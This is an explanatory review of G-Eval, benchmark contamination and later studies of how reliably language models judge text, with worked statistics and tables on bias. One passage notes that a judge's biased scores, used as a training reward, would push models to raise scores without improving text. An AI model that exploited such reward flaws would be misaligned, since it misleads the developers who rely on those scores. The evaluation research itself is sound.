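# G-Eval and benchmark contamination: two EMNLP 2023 papers on evaluating language models

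## What were the two EMNLP 2023 papers responding to?

Two papers presented at EMNLP 2023 in Singapore in December responded to weaknesses in the older ways of scoring language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, proposed using GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to grade texts written by other programs. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, warned that models may have been trained on the test questions, which would make their scores too high.

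### The conference and its two tracks

EMNLP, short for Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, is one of the three leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to process human language. It has met every year since 1996 under a special interest group of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). NLP conference papers are peer reviewed and count as full publications. The 2023 meeting received 4,909 submissions, according to the chairs' preface in ACL's *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2023). The chairs accepted 1,047 papers, or 21.3%, for the main conference and 1,060 more for a companion volume, Findings.

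Findings began in 2020 as a publication for sound papers not accepted to the main conference. Artzi's *EMNLP Findings* (2020) quotes the announcement, which required reviewers to agree that a paper was original and its method sound, but set "no requirement for high perceived impact". Artzi worried that an official outlet for "narrow" work would bias main-conference reviewers against unfashionable topics. The organisers of ACL, a sister conference, explained in their *FAQ for the Decision Process, Camera-ready Version, and Findings* (2021) that their acceptance rate was so low that without Findings they would have to reject a lot of good work.

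G-Eval is in the main proceedings (pages 2511–2522) and the contamination paper is in Findings (pages 10776–10787). Both volumes draw on the same round of review, so the difference in volume doesn't show which paper is right.

### Benchmarks and the unseen test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. CoNLL-2003, for example, is a collection of news text in which people marked the names of persons, places and organisations. These marks are the labels that a program has to reproduce. Benchmark makers usually divide the data into three splits. A program learns from the training split. Its developers use the development split to choose between versions and adjust settings. They leave the test split alone until the end, then publish the program's score on it. Many benchmarks also have a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by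 their test scores.

All of this depends on the test split being new to the model. Sainz and colleagues say test data must be "totally unseen during development". The score is useful only as an estimate of how the program would do on other sentences of the same kind. A program that just stored the labelled test sentences would get every one of them right, but it would be useless for labelling tomorrow's newspaper. Suppose a model would label 60% of new sentences correctly, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test split. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, and nobody can tell from that score alone how much of it comes from memorisation.

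Milder breaches also distort scores. If a team tries fifty versions of a program on the test split and reports the best one, that version's score is partly due to luck on those particular items. The development split is meant for choosing between versions. Some organisers also withhold the test labels, so developers can only submit their program's answers for scoring.

### Scoring text against a reference

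Summaries, translations and chatbot replies are harder to evaluate than tasks with a single right answer, such as marking the names in a sentence, because several different versions can be good. People can rate them, but that is slow, expensive and hard for other teams to reproduce. For two decades, most researchers therefore relied on reference-based metrics, which score how closely a text matches a human-written answer, called the reference.

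The best-known of these are BLEU, which dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation, and ROUGE, which dates from 2004 and comes from summarisation. Both count shared sequences of words. ROUGE-1 looks at single words and ROUGE-2 at pairs of neighbouring words. In their simplest form they give the share of the reference's words or pairs that turn up in the summary. BLEU works in the other direction. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it takes the share of the candidate's sequences that occur in the reference, p₁ to p₄, and combines them:

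BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a factor that falls below 1 when the candidate is shorter than the reference.

Now take the reference "The council rejected the plan to close the library", and two candidate summaries.

| Candidate | Reference words found | Reference pairs found | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The council approved the plan to close the library" | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 0.66 |
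| "Councillors voted to keep the library open" | 3 of 9 | 1 of 8 | 0 |

The candidate with "approved" reports the opposite of what happened, yet it gets by far the higher score on every measure because neither metric measures meaning. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole collection of texts, where scores of zero are rare, but the error is in the same direction there.

How much this matters depends on the task. Overlap works well for short answers, where there are few ways to be right. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) found that ROUGE-L, a variant based on the longest series of words two texts share in the same order, was as effective on short answers as GPT-4 given the reference. On long English answers, its agreement with human raters was only 0.48, against 0.58 for GPT-4 with the reference. Translation researchers had turned against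 overlap metrics earlier. *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023) cites a 2022 report on a contest among translation metrics with "Stop using BLEU" in its title. Liu and colleagues also raise the practical objection that every new task needs new references, which people have to be paid to write.

The references may also be bad. Sottana, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluation Metrics in the Era of GPT-4*, another paper from the main proceedings of EMNLP 2023, on summarising news, simplifying text and correcting grammar. For each task, three reviewers with degrees in English read 100 items and scored four outputs for each item on several criteria. Three of the outputs came from models and the fourth was the benchmark's own reference. Sottana and colleagues then turned each reviewer's scores into a ranking and averaged the ranks.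 For summaries of articles from a widely used CNN and Daily Mail collection, the average ranks were as follows (1 is best, 4 is worst).

| Source of summary | ROUGE | Relevance | Fluency | Coherence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| T0pp (open model) | 31.62 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.83 |
| GPT-3 | 27.19 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT | 25.72 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

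All three reviewers ranked the references last on all four criteria, and their order of the three models was the reverse of the ROUGE order on each. On a scale from 1 to 5, the reviewers' average coherence scores ranged from 2.87 to 3.64 for the references and from 4.87 to 4.90 for ChatGPT.

In text simplification the reference again came last on fluency and on keeping the meaning, and shared last place on simplicity. The model with the best automatic score there, Flan-T5, had often returned its input unchanged, so it had simplified nothing. Grammar correction was less clear-cut, with the reference mostly second worst. (For that task the team had to use the development split, because the organisers had not fully disclosed the test split.)

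The study was small, with three reviewers and 100 items per task. The reviewers' agreement looks very high, but it concerns the order of four sources, not the marks for single texts. Their average marks for the fluency of the reference summaries were 1.87, 2.24 and 3.40, so they differed a good deal on how bad these were. All three still ranked them worst of the four, and this is the part of the finding that matters. But it applies to the references in one old collection and doesn't show that people in general write worse summaries than ChatGPT.

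Sottana and colleagues leave open whether the metrics or the references are at fault. Poor references alone could explain the reversal for the news summaries, since resembling the text that readers like least doesn't make a summary good. Better references would not help with the library example, where the reference is fine and the error comes from the counting.

### How researchers test a metric

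In a meta-evaluation, researchers test an evaluation method by running it on texts that people have already rated and comparing its scores with the human ratings. SummEval, the collection that matters most for G-Eval, contains human ratings of machine-written summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Such comparisons mostly use two statistics, one for scores and one for choices.

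The Spearman correlation is a number from -1 to 1 for how well two rankings of the same items agree. With no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Say people rank four summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and a metric ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4. The differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0 (the sign drops out on squaring), so Σd² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Had the metric swapped the best and the worst summary instead, Σd² would be 18 and ρ would be -0.8. A complete reversal, like the one between ROUGE and the reviewers in the table above, gives -1. Only order counts. A grader who gives every text a point too much can still reach a perfect 1, which is harmless for comparing models and a serious fault if somebody needs to know whether a text is good enough.

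ROUGE does badly by this measure. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on SummEval, its average correlations with human ratings were 0.192 for ROUGE-1, 0.205 for ROUGE-2 and 0.165 for ROUGE-L. The references may again explain some of this, since SummEval draws on the same CNN and Daily Mail articles. But the wording of the summaries also matters. On a separate test of whether summaries stay true to their source, ROUGE-L's correlation was 0.324 where the summaries mostly lifted phrases from the article, but close to zero (-0.011) where they rephrased it freely.

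Many evaluations ask for a choice and not a score: answer A or answer B, harmful or harmless. The simplest measure is then the share of cases in which two raters agree, but two people who tossed coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement to expect by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If two raters each choose answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, then by chance both would choose A in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of cases and B in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so p_e is 0.58. If they agree on 85% of pairs, kappa is (0.85 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.64, which is well below the raw agreement of 85%.

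The correction for chance has the largest effect when one answer is rare. If two raters each call 95% of replies harmless and agree on 90% of them, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. Their kappa is therefore slightly below zero, and they may never have labeled the same reply harmful.

### The two claims

A benchmark score can mislead if the grading is poor or if the test questions were in the model's training data. Even a perfect grader gives full marks to a memorised answer, and a score on unseen questions is still unreliable if the grader rates wrong answers above correct ones.

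Liu and colleagues addressed the grading. They claimed that a strong language model can grade a summary without a reference, using only the source text and a description of what to look for. Such a grader is now usually called a model judge, or LLM-as-a-judge. Others had already tried the idea, and by early 2023 developers were using GPT-4 to compare chatbots, but Liu and colleagues noted that nobody had systematically examined whether the marks were valid. With GPT-4 as the judge, G-Eval reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings on SummEval, more than twice the figure for any version of ROUGE. They also worried that such a judge may favour text written by language models.

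Sainz and colleagues were responding to data contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes material from the benchmark later used to test it. A research team that trained its own model could keep the test split out of the training data. By 2023, most teams were testing models that others had trained on trillions of words from the web, where many benchmarks are available with their answers, and the makers of the leading models kept their training data secret. Sainz and colleagues argue that contaminated models will look better than their rivals and, worse, that researchers who run experiments on them will publish false conclusions and discard true ones. Their position paper doesn't estimate how common contamination is and states that its extent is unknown. They think that using only benchmarks with private test labels would leave many tasks without a benchmark for the time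 being, so they call for researchers to measure and record contamination for each benchmark. The study of reference summaries may have had this problem, since Sottana and colleagues thought it "very likely" that some of their models had been trained on the datasets in their comparison.

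## How does G-Eval grade a text, and how well did it match human raters?

G-Eval has a language model grade a text by filling in a form. The model receives a prompt (its input text) containing a news article, a summary of the article and written instructions for one criterion, and it returns a number. G-Eval uses four separate prompts for each summary, one each for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

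### From instructions to a score

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with coherence. A person writes the first part of the prompt, which explains that the model will get one summary of a news article and has to "rate the summary on one metric". It then defines coherence, scored from 1 to 5, as the collective quality of all the sentences. A good summary should be well organised and build from sentence to sentence, rather than being a heap of related facts.

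The model writes the second part after the researcher adds the line "Evaluation Steps:". For coherence, it produced three steps: read the article and identify its main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues call this "auto chain-of-thought", after a technique in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The name is a little misleading, because the model writes these steps before it receives any summary. The steps are extra instructions that stay the same for every text.

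The prompt ends with the article, the summary and a form headed "Evaluation Form (scores ONLY)", with one open line, "Coherence:". The model should continue with a digit. (The prompts are not always consistent. For judging how engaging a chatbot's reply is, the generated steps end with a request for a brief explanation, while the form below still demands scores only.)

Taking that digit as the grade has two drawbacks. One digit often dominates, such as 3 on a five-point scale, so the marks hardly vary and correlate poorly with human ratings. Models also tend to return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, which leaves many ties between texts of slightly different quality. G-Eval therefore averages all the possible scores, weighted by their probability:

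score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

s₁ to sₙ are the scores the prompt allows, and p(sᵢ) is the probability that the model outputs sᵢ. Users could not get these probabilities from GPT-4 at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by running each prompt 20 times with random variation in the output and counting how often each score appeared.

Suppose the 20 runs for one summary return one 1, eight 2s, nine 3s and two 4s. The estimated probabilities are 0.05, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.10, and the score is 0.05 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.10 × 4 = 2.60. Another summary might get twelve 3s and eight 4s, for a score of 3.40. The most frequent digit is 3 for both, so the summaries would tie without the weighting.

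Twenty runs give a fairly rough estimate. The standard error in the first example is about 0.16, so a second batch of twenty could easily average 2.45 or 2.75.

### Results on three collections

The main test was on SummEval. It has 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each, according to *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation* (Chiang and Lee, 2023), a re-examination of G-Eval in the Findings of EMNLP 2023. Three crowd workers and two experts rated every summary.

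The strongest rival was UniEval, a much smaller model that Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*. They trained it to answer yes-or-no questions about a text's quality, using artificially damaged texts as the bad examples. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings. Its last column is recalculated from the four before it.

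| Method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Printed average | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 | 0.409 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 | 0.536 |
| GPT-4 without weighting | 0.560 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.502 | 0.519 |
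| GPT-4 without generated steps | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.483 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4, bare prompt | 0.513 | 0.421 | 0.447 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.465 |

G-Eval's headline average of 0.514 does not match the columns it summarizes, which average about 0.536. A late correction probably explains part of the gap. Microsoft's *Evaluating the performance of LLM summarization prompts*, a guide for developers, gives G-Eval's fluency result as 0.455, where the proceedings have 0.506, so the fluency figure seems to have changed between versions while the average stayed the same. But the columns would still average 0.523 with the lower figure, so this can't be the whole explanation. For the bare prompt, which only asks GPT-4 for a score from 1 to 5, the printed average of 0.479 is identical to the relevance figure and may be a copying error.

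These errors don't change the main result, since G-Eval with GPT-4 beats UniEval on either average. But they do change how much each part of the method appears to contribute. With the printed averages, the complete method scores only 0.035 higher than a bare prompt, which already beats UniEval. With the recalculated averages, the gain is 0.071 and the bare prompt falls slightly behind UniEval. Most of that gain comes from the task description and criteria, which people wrote. Removing the generated steps lowers the average by 0.016, and removing the weighting lowers it by about the same amount.

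The weighting even appears to hurt G-Eval on Kendall's tau, another measure in the paper, which compares the number of pairs of summaries that a metric puts in the right order with the number it gets wrong. G-Eval's tau was 0.418 with weighting and 0.446 without. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, which count as neither right nor wrong, so a grader that gives many equal marks avoids errors on close pairs.

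If there were no ties, a tau of 0.418 would mean that G-Eval, using GPT-4, ordered 71% of pairs as people did, compared with 69% for UniEval, 58% for ROUGE-1 and 50% for random guessing.

The second collection, Topical-Chat, contains 360 chatbot and human replies in conversations, rated for qualities such as naturalness. Liu and colleagues reported a Spearman correlation of 0.588 for G-Eval with GPT-4 and 0.417 for UniEval, which was by far G-Eval's biggest lead. But Zhong and colleagues had reported 0.577 for UniEval on this collection. Chiang and Lee noticed that the caption of the G-Eval table lists Spearman and Kendall correlations, while the column headings stand for Pearson and Spearman. The 0.417 is therefore probably a Kendall figure in the Spearman column. With 0.577 in its place, the lead shrinks from 0.171 to 0.011. That now looks like G-Eval's smallest lead on the three collections,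 although Liu and colleagues claimed that it was especially good at open-ended tasks such as dialogue.

The third collection, QAGS, tests whether a metric can detect summaries with claims that the article doesn't support. G-Eval used a simple question about factual inconsistency for this test. Its Spearman correlation with human ratings averaged 0.611, against 0.575 for UniEval. Its lead was larger on summaries that rephrase the article freely (0.537 to 0.488) than on summaries that mostly copy from it (0.685 to 0.662). On the mostly copied summaries, G-Eval trailed UniEval 0.631 to 0.682 by Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves and not just their ranks.

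With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, G-Eval matched human raters less closely than UniEval did on both summary collections, with correlations of 0.401 on SummEval and 0.461 on QAGS. The choice of model affected the results far more than the generated steps or the weighting did.

### Did GPT-4 favour machine-written summaries?

Liu and colleagues tested for a bias toward machine-written text using data from Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*. Zhang and colleagues had paid freelance writers to summarise news articles in about 50 words. Other people then compared these summaries with GPT-3.5's summaries of the same articles, without knowing which was which.

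Liu and colleagues sorted the pairs by whether people preferred the writer's summary, preferred GPT-3.5's or found them equally good, and had GPT-4 score every summary. GPT-3.5's summaries had the higher average in all three groups, even where people preferred the writer's. The scores partly followed human preferences, since the writers' summaries scored higher where people preferred them than where people preferred GPT-3.5's. All the averages lay between 3.75 and 4 on the five-point scale, so the gaps were small.

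Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that good summaries are hard to tell apart. Human raters' agreement on which summary they preferred was only 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The other explanation is a real bias, because a model may judge quality by the same criteria when it writes and when it grades.

The low agreement among raters weakens the test considerably. A label such as "people preferred the human summary" often reflects one person's taste, and another rater might have put the pair in a different group, so GPT-4's scores did not contradict a clear human verdict. Still, the raters as a whole had no preference between the two sources, while GPT-4's average scores favored GPT-3.5's summaries in every group. Style could also explain this, because GPT-3.5 copied much longer stretches of the article than the human writers did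 (12.1 words on average, against 2.1), and GPT-4 may have scored close copying higher. Liu and colleagues call their test preliminary, which seems right, and later studies of judge bias have had better data.

G-Eval's warning about training doesn't depend on the size of the judge's bias. Developers can use a judge's scores as a reward, training a model to produce more of whatever scores well. If the judge favours a feature that readers don't care about, training will reinforce that feature, and the scores will rise whether or not the text gets better.

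Liu and colleagues also note that most strong models were closed or cost money, and that their makers kept updating them, so the same text might get a different score a few months later. They acknowledge that they tested only summarisation and dialogue, not the free-form requests people were starting to type into chatbots, where what counts as a good answer depends on the user.

### Chiang and Lee's re-examination

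Chiang and Lee tested which parts of G-Eval's method helped. They had little access to GPT-4, so they used ChatGPT, a weaker model. They varied the prompt and, like G-Eval, averaged 20 runs. The results below are Pearson correlations with the SummEval ratings, so they are not comparable with the Spearman figures above.

| Prompt for ChatGPT | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
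| Generated steps, score only (G-Eval) | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
| No steps, score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| No steps, free answer | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| No steps, score then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| No steps, analysis then score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

The generated steps raised the correlation with human ratings on three criteria and lowered it on fluency, and all four differences were statistically significant. On Topical-Chat, the steps made no significant difference on three criteria and lowered the correlation on the fourth, which is whether a reply uses the fact it was supposed to use. Chiang and Lee were not surprised, since the steps often just paraphrase the criteria.

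The "scores ONLY" instruction did more damage. Asking for an analysis before the score raised the correlation for coherence from 0.450 to 0.635, which is higher than the 0.581 they calculated for GPT-4 from Liu and colleagues' released outputs. (On the other three criteria GPT-4 stayed ahead.)

The correlations rose even when ChatGPT gave its score before the explanation, when the explanation could not have influenced the score. In the free-answer version, too, ChatGPT mostly returned only a number. The table therefore doesn't support reasoning first as the full explanation for ChatGPT's better grading. Chiang and Lee suggest that asking for an explanation shifts the model toward scores that are easier to justify, but they did not test this.

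Prompts that asked for an explanation also gave more stable results. When Chiang and Lee lowered the temperature, which controls randomness, from 1 to 0.3, the G-Eval prompt's correlation with human ratings of coherence fell from 0.450 to 0.356. The correlation for a prompt that asked for analysis before the rating fell only from 0.635 to 0.589. Opening the prompt by telling ChatGPT to act as a professional human evaluator had a similar effect, with correlations of 0.308 for the G-Eval prompt and 0.589 for the analysis-first prompt.

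Chiang and Lee could not reproduce the published correlations, even with Liu and colleagues' own code and saved GPT-4 outputs, though their recalculated values for Kendall's tau differ from those in the proceedings by at most 0.024. The released fluency results came from a prompt without the generated steps, while the prompts for the other three criteria included them. The fluency prompt also asked for a score from 1 to 3, although the human raters had used a scale from 1 to 5 and rather different criteria. These faults make the fluency results, and any average that includes them, a poor test of the generated steps, but they probably do not undermine the rest.

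### Which claims survive?

The central claim, that a model can grade summaries without a reference, still holds for strong models. Microsoft repeated the SummEval test with reworded prompts and got averages of 0.516 and 0.496 from two versions of GPT-4. This shows that the result didn't depend on the exact wording, though it was not an outside replication, because Liu and colleagues also worked at Microsoft.

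How well G-Eval matches human raters depends on the model that does the grading. Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton (2025), in *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too*, ran G-Eval with two small open models and got only 0.27 and 0.32 on SummEval, well below UniEval. People still use the method with open models. *EvalSense* (2026), for instance, applied it to clinical notes that a model had written from doctor-patient conversations, with judges of 8 to 27 billion parameters. A team using an open model can't rely on the GPT-4 figures and has to check its own judge against human ratings.

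The probability weighting has held up best of G-Eval's inventions. In Lawrence and colleagues' experiments, G-Eval beat plain scoring with the same prompt in five of six averages across two models and three collections. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found the weighted average more accurate than the single most probable judgment in 92 of 120 cases. For example, when GPT-4o graded answers one at a time without writing an explanation, using the average raised its accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 84% to 88%.

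The claim for the generated steps is weak. They gained 0.016 with GPT-4, and with ChatGPT they sometimes made things worse.

The evidence is mixed on whether a judge should explain its scores. Chiang and Lee advise always asking for an explanation, but Wang and colleagues found that leaving it out gave better results in 30 of 40 cases when judges scored answers and the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability. Once the model has written one line of reasoning, nearly all the probability falls on one score, which leaves little to average. This may not contradict Chiang and Lee, because they averaged 20 runs with up to 20 different explanations, whereas Wang and colleagues generated just one.

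The order of the score and explanation also matters, at least for some judges. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter open model agreed more closely with people when it gave its score before its explanation. Stopping after the score then cut the output from about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 10. But in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges generally became less consistent without an explanation, although the strongest models held steady or improved on hard comparisons.

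## How reliable are language models as judges, in general use and in safety tests?

The best model judges are now nearly as accurate as an answer key when a question has a right answer. They do much worse on questions that divide experts. In safety tests, judges raise false alarms and miss real harm.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the broadest test of everyday judging. In March and April 2026, the researchers tested 21 judges from nine companies on three collections of paired answers and gathered about 541,000 judgments. Each time, the judge was given a request with two answers, A and B, and chose the better one.

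### Agreement with human labels

The three collections record different things. The ranges below run from the worst judge to the best.

| Collection | Pairs | What the label records | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | Which answer an expert preferred | 79–85% | 0.376–0.511 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | Which answer is correct | 65–96% | 0.271–0.875 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | Which answer was chosen over the other | 83–96% | 0.616–0.898 |

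JudgeBench separates the judges most clearly. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa there, while GPT-4o, a widely used judge, reached only 0.309. GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 67% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. On MT-Bench, the same two judges had similar kappas of 0.489 and 0.451.

A good result on one collection is a poor predictor of results on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the top four on all three collections.

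Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, or cut it to a minimum, so that all the judges were tested under similar conditions. The results could differ with reasoning on, perhaps most on the mathematics and coding problems in JudgeBench.

### Why does 85% agreement become a kappa of 0.48?

On MT-Bench, a judge with 85% raw agreement typically had a kappa near 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. If two raters used the three labels (A, B or tie) roughly equally, they would agree a third of the time by chance. But correcting for that gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. Chance agreement would have to be 71% to bring kappa down to 0.48.

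Ties are the more likely cause of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. The raw figure excludes pairs that the human rater called a tie, while kappa seems to include them, though Norman and colleagues don't say so explicitly. Suppose people prefer A in 40% of pairs, prefer B in 40% and call 20% a tie. A judge never calls a tie, picks A and B equally often, and agrees with people on 85% of the pairs they didn't call ties. Over all pairs, its raw agreement is 0.8 × 0.85 = 68%, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 40%, and kappa is (0.68 − 0.40)/0.60, or 0.47. Without the ties, kappa would be 0.70.

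A second study fits this explanation. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026) included ties in both raw agreement and kappa on 400 MT-Bench pairs. The best judge had 71.0% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.549, which implies chance agreement of about 36%, close to the expected third.

So the low kappas on MT-Bench probably come in large part from judges that pick a winner where people saw a tie. That does little harm to a comparison of two models if the judge's picks on close pairs split evenly between them, but a biased judge picks one model more often.

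### Position, length and formatting

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first position half the time. They measured bias as how far the share of first-position choices was from 0.5. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, so Qwen chose one of the two positions 69% of the time.

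The table adds two other measures for five of the judges. Test-retest reliability measures how closely a judge's verdicts match when it is given the same items again, with a maximum of 1. The last two columns give the share of answer pairs on which the verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped.

| Judge | Position bias | Test-retest, MT-Bench | Changed verdicts, MT-Bench | Changed verdicts, JudgeBench |
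|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study and also the most biased. Repeating a test can't reveal this bias because the judge makes the same mistake every time. Minimax M2.7 had a small position bias, but its verdict changed on 18.1% of pairs. The changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, so the bias figure alone would make the model look much steadier than it is.

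Soumik found almost no position bias (0.04 or less) in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the two answers in that test were identical, so "tie" was the obvious verdict. Norman and colleagues used real pairs of different answers, which is closer to how people use judges.

The two studies also differ in their results on length. In Norman and colleagues' data, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Soumik padded 50 answers to almost three times their length without improving them, then subtracted the share of verdicts for the short version from the share for the long one. The result was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, -0.04 for GPT-4o and -0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which chose the shorter version slightly more often. Padding isolates the effect of length better than comparing ordinary answers, which also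 differ in quality. Fifty pairs is a small sample, but gaps of 0.40 are too large to dismiss, and Norman and colleagues themselves warn against concluding that length bias is gone.

Formatting had a larger effect. Soumik gave judges the same content as plain prose and in markdown, the simple code for headings, bold type and bullet points. The preference for markdown, calculated in the same way as for length, was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time. Two people, who might have found the formatted version easier to use, chose it only 57% of the time on average.

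Running the judge a second time with the two answers in reverse order, and counting a split verdict as a tie, removes much of the position effect. When Soumik combined this with a list of criteria and step-by-step reasoning, agreement with human raters on MT-Bench rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of that gain may come from the extra ties, since the human raters called ties too.

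Detailed criteria don't guarantee that a judge applies them. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four older judges score answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. The five scores left 26% of the variation in the verdict unexplained for GPT-4o mini, and up to 91% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Most of the scores also had correlations above 0.93 with each other, so the judges hardly distinguished between those criteria. Some of the unexplained variation comes from the prompt, which told judges to weigh the criteria differently for different subjects, but this is unlikely to account for a share as high as 91%.

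### Steps for checking a judge

Norman and colleagues propose five steps before anyone relies on a judge:

1. Report kappa next to raw agreement and treat kappa as the main figure.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times on the same items, with the randomness setting at zero and no reuse of stored answers.
4. Test it on at least two collections, one that records preferences and one that records correct answers.
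5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The first step only helps if both figures cover the same pairs. The second step should include the share of changed verdicts, or a judge like Minimax M2.7 will pass too easily. The limit of 0.10 is also generous, since a judge with a bias of 0.09 chooses one position 59% of the time. No step tests for formatting bias, which was the largest bias in Soumik's data.

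### A model's own text, and a new judge

Liu and colleagues worried that a judge would favour text written by models like itself. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that judges favour their own output in their 2024 paper, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Soumik later gave judges 50 pairs with one answer from Gemini and one from Claude, and the judges did not consistently prefer their own family. Soumik also cites a 2026 finding by Yang and colleagues that self-preference was not strongly related to a judge's capability, so a team can't assume that a stronger judge is free of it. A judge from a different family than the models under test is safer, although it could still favour models that share its preference for markdown.

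Liu and colleagues also worried that scores would shift when a company updates its model. Norman and colleagues' figures for two OpenAI judges and their successors illustrate this.

| Change of judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 | 0.451 to 0.457 | 0.309 to 0.606 | 0.045 to 0.083 |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.4 mini | 0.396 to 0.376 | 0.325 to 0.372 | 0.047 to 0.013 |

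GPT-5.4 is far better than GPT-4o at finding the correct answer, but its position bias is nearly twice as large. The smaller successor is less biased and agrees slightly less with people's preferences. If a team switches judges between two tests, a model's score can change even if its answers stay the same. To compare the results, the team has to regrade the old answers with the new judge.

### Judging research proposals

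*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better, a judgment with no answer key and little agreement among experts. This matters to AI companies that hope to automate such research, since picking a poor project wastes time and money.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time.

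Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those are among the 92 pairs, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers it.

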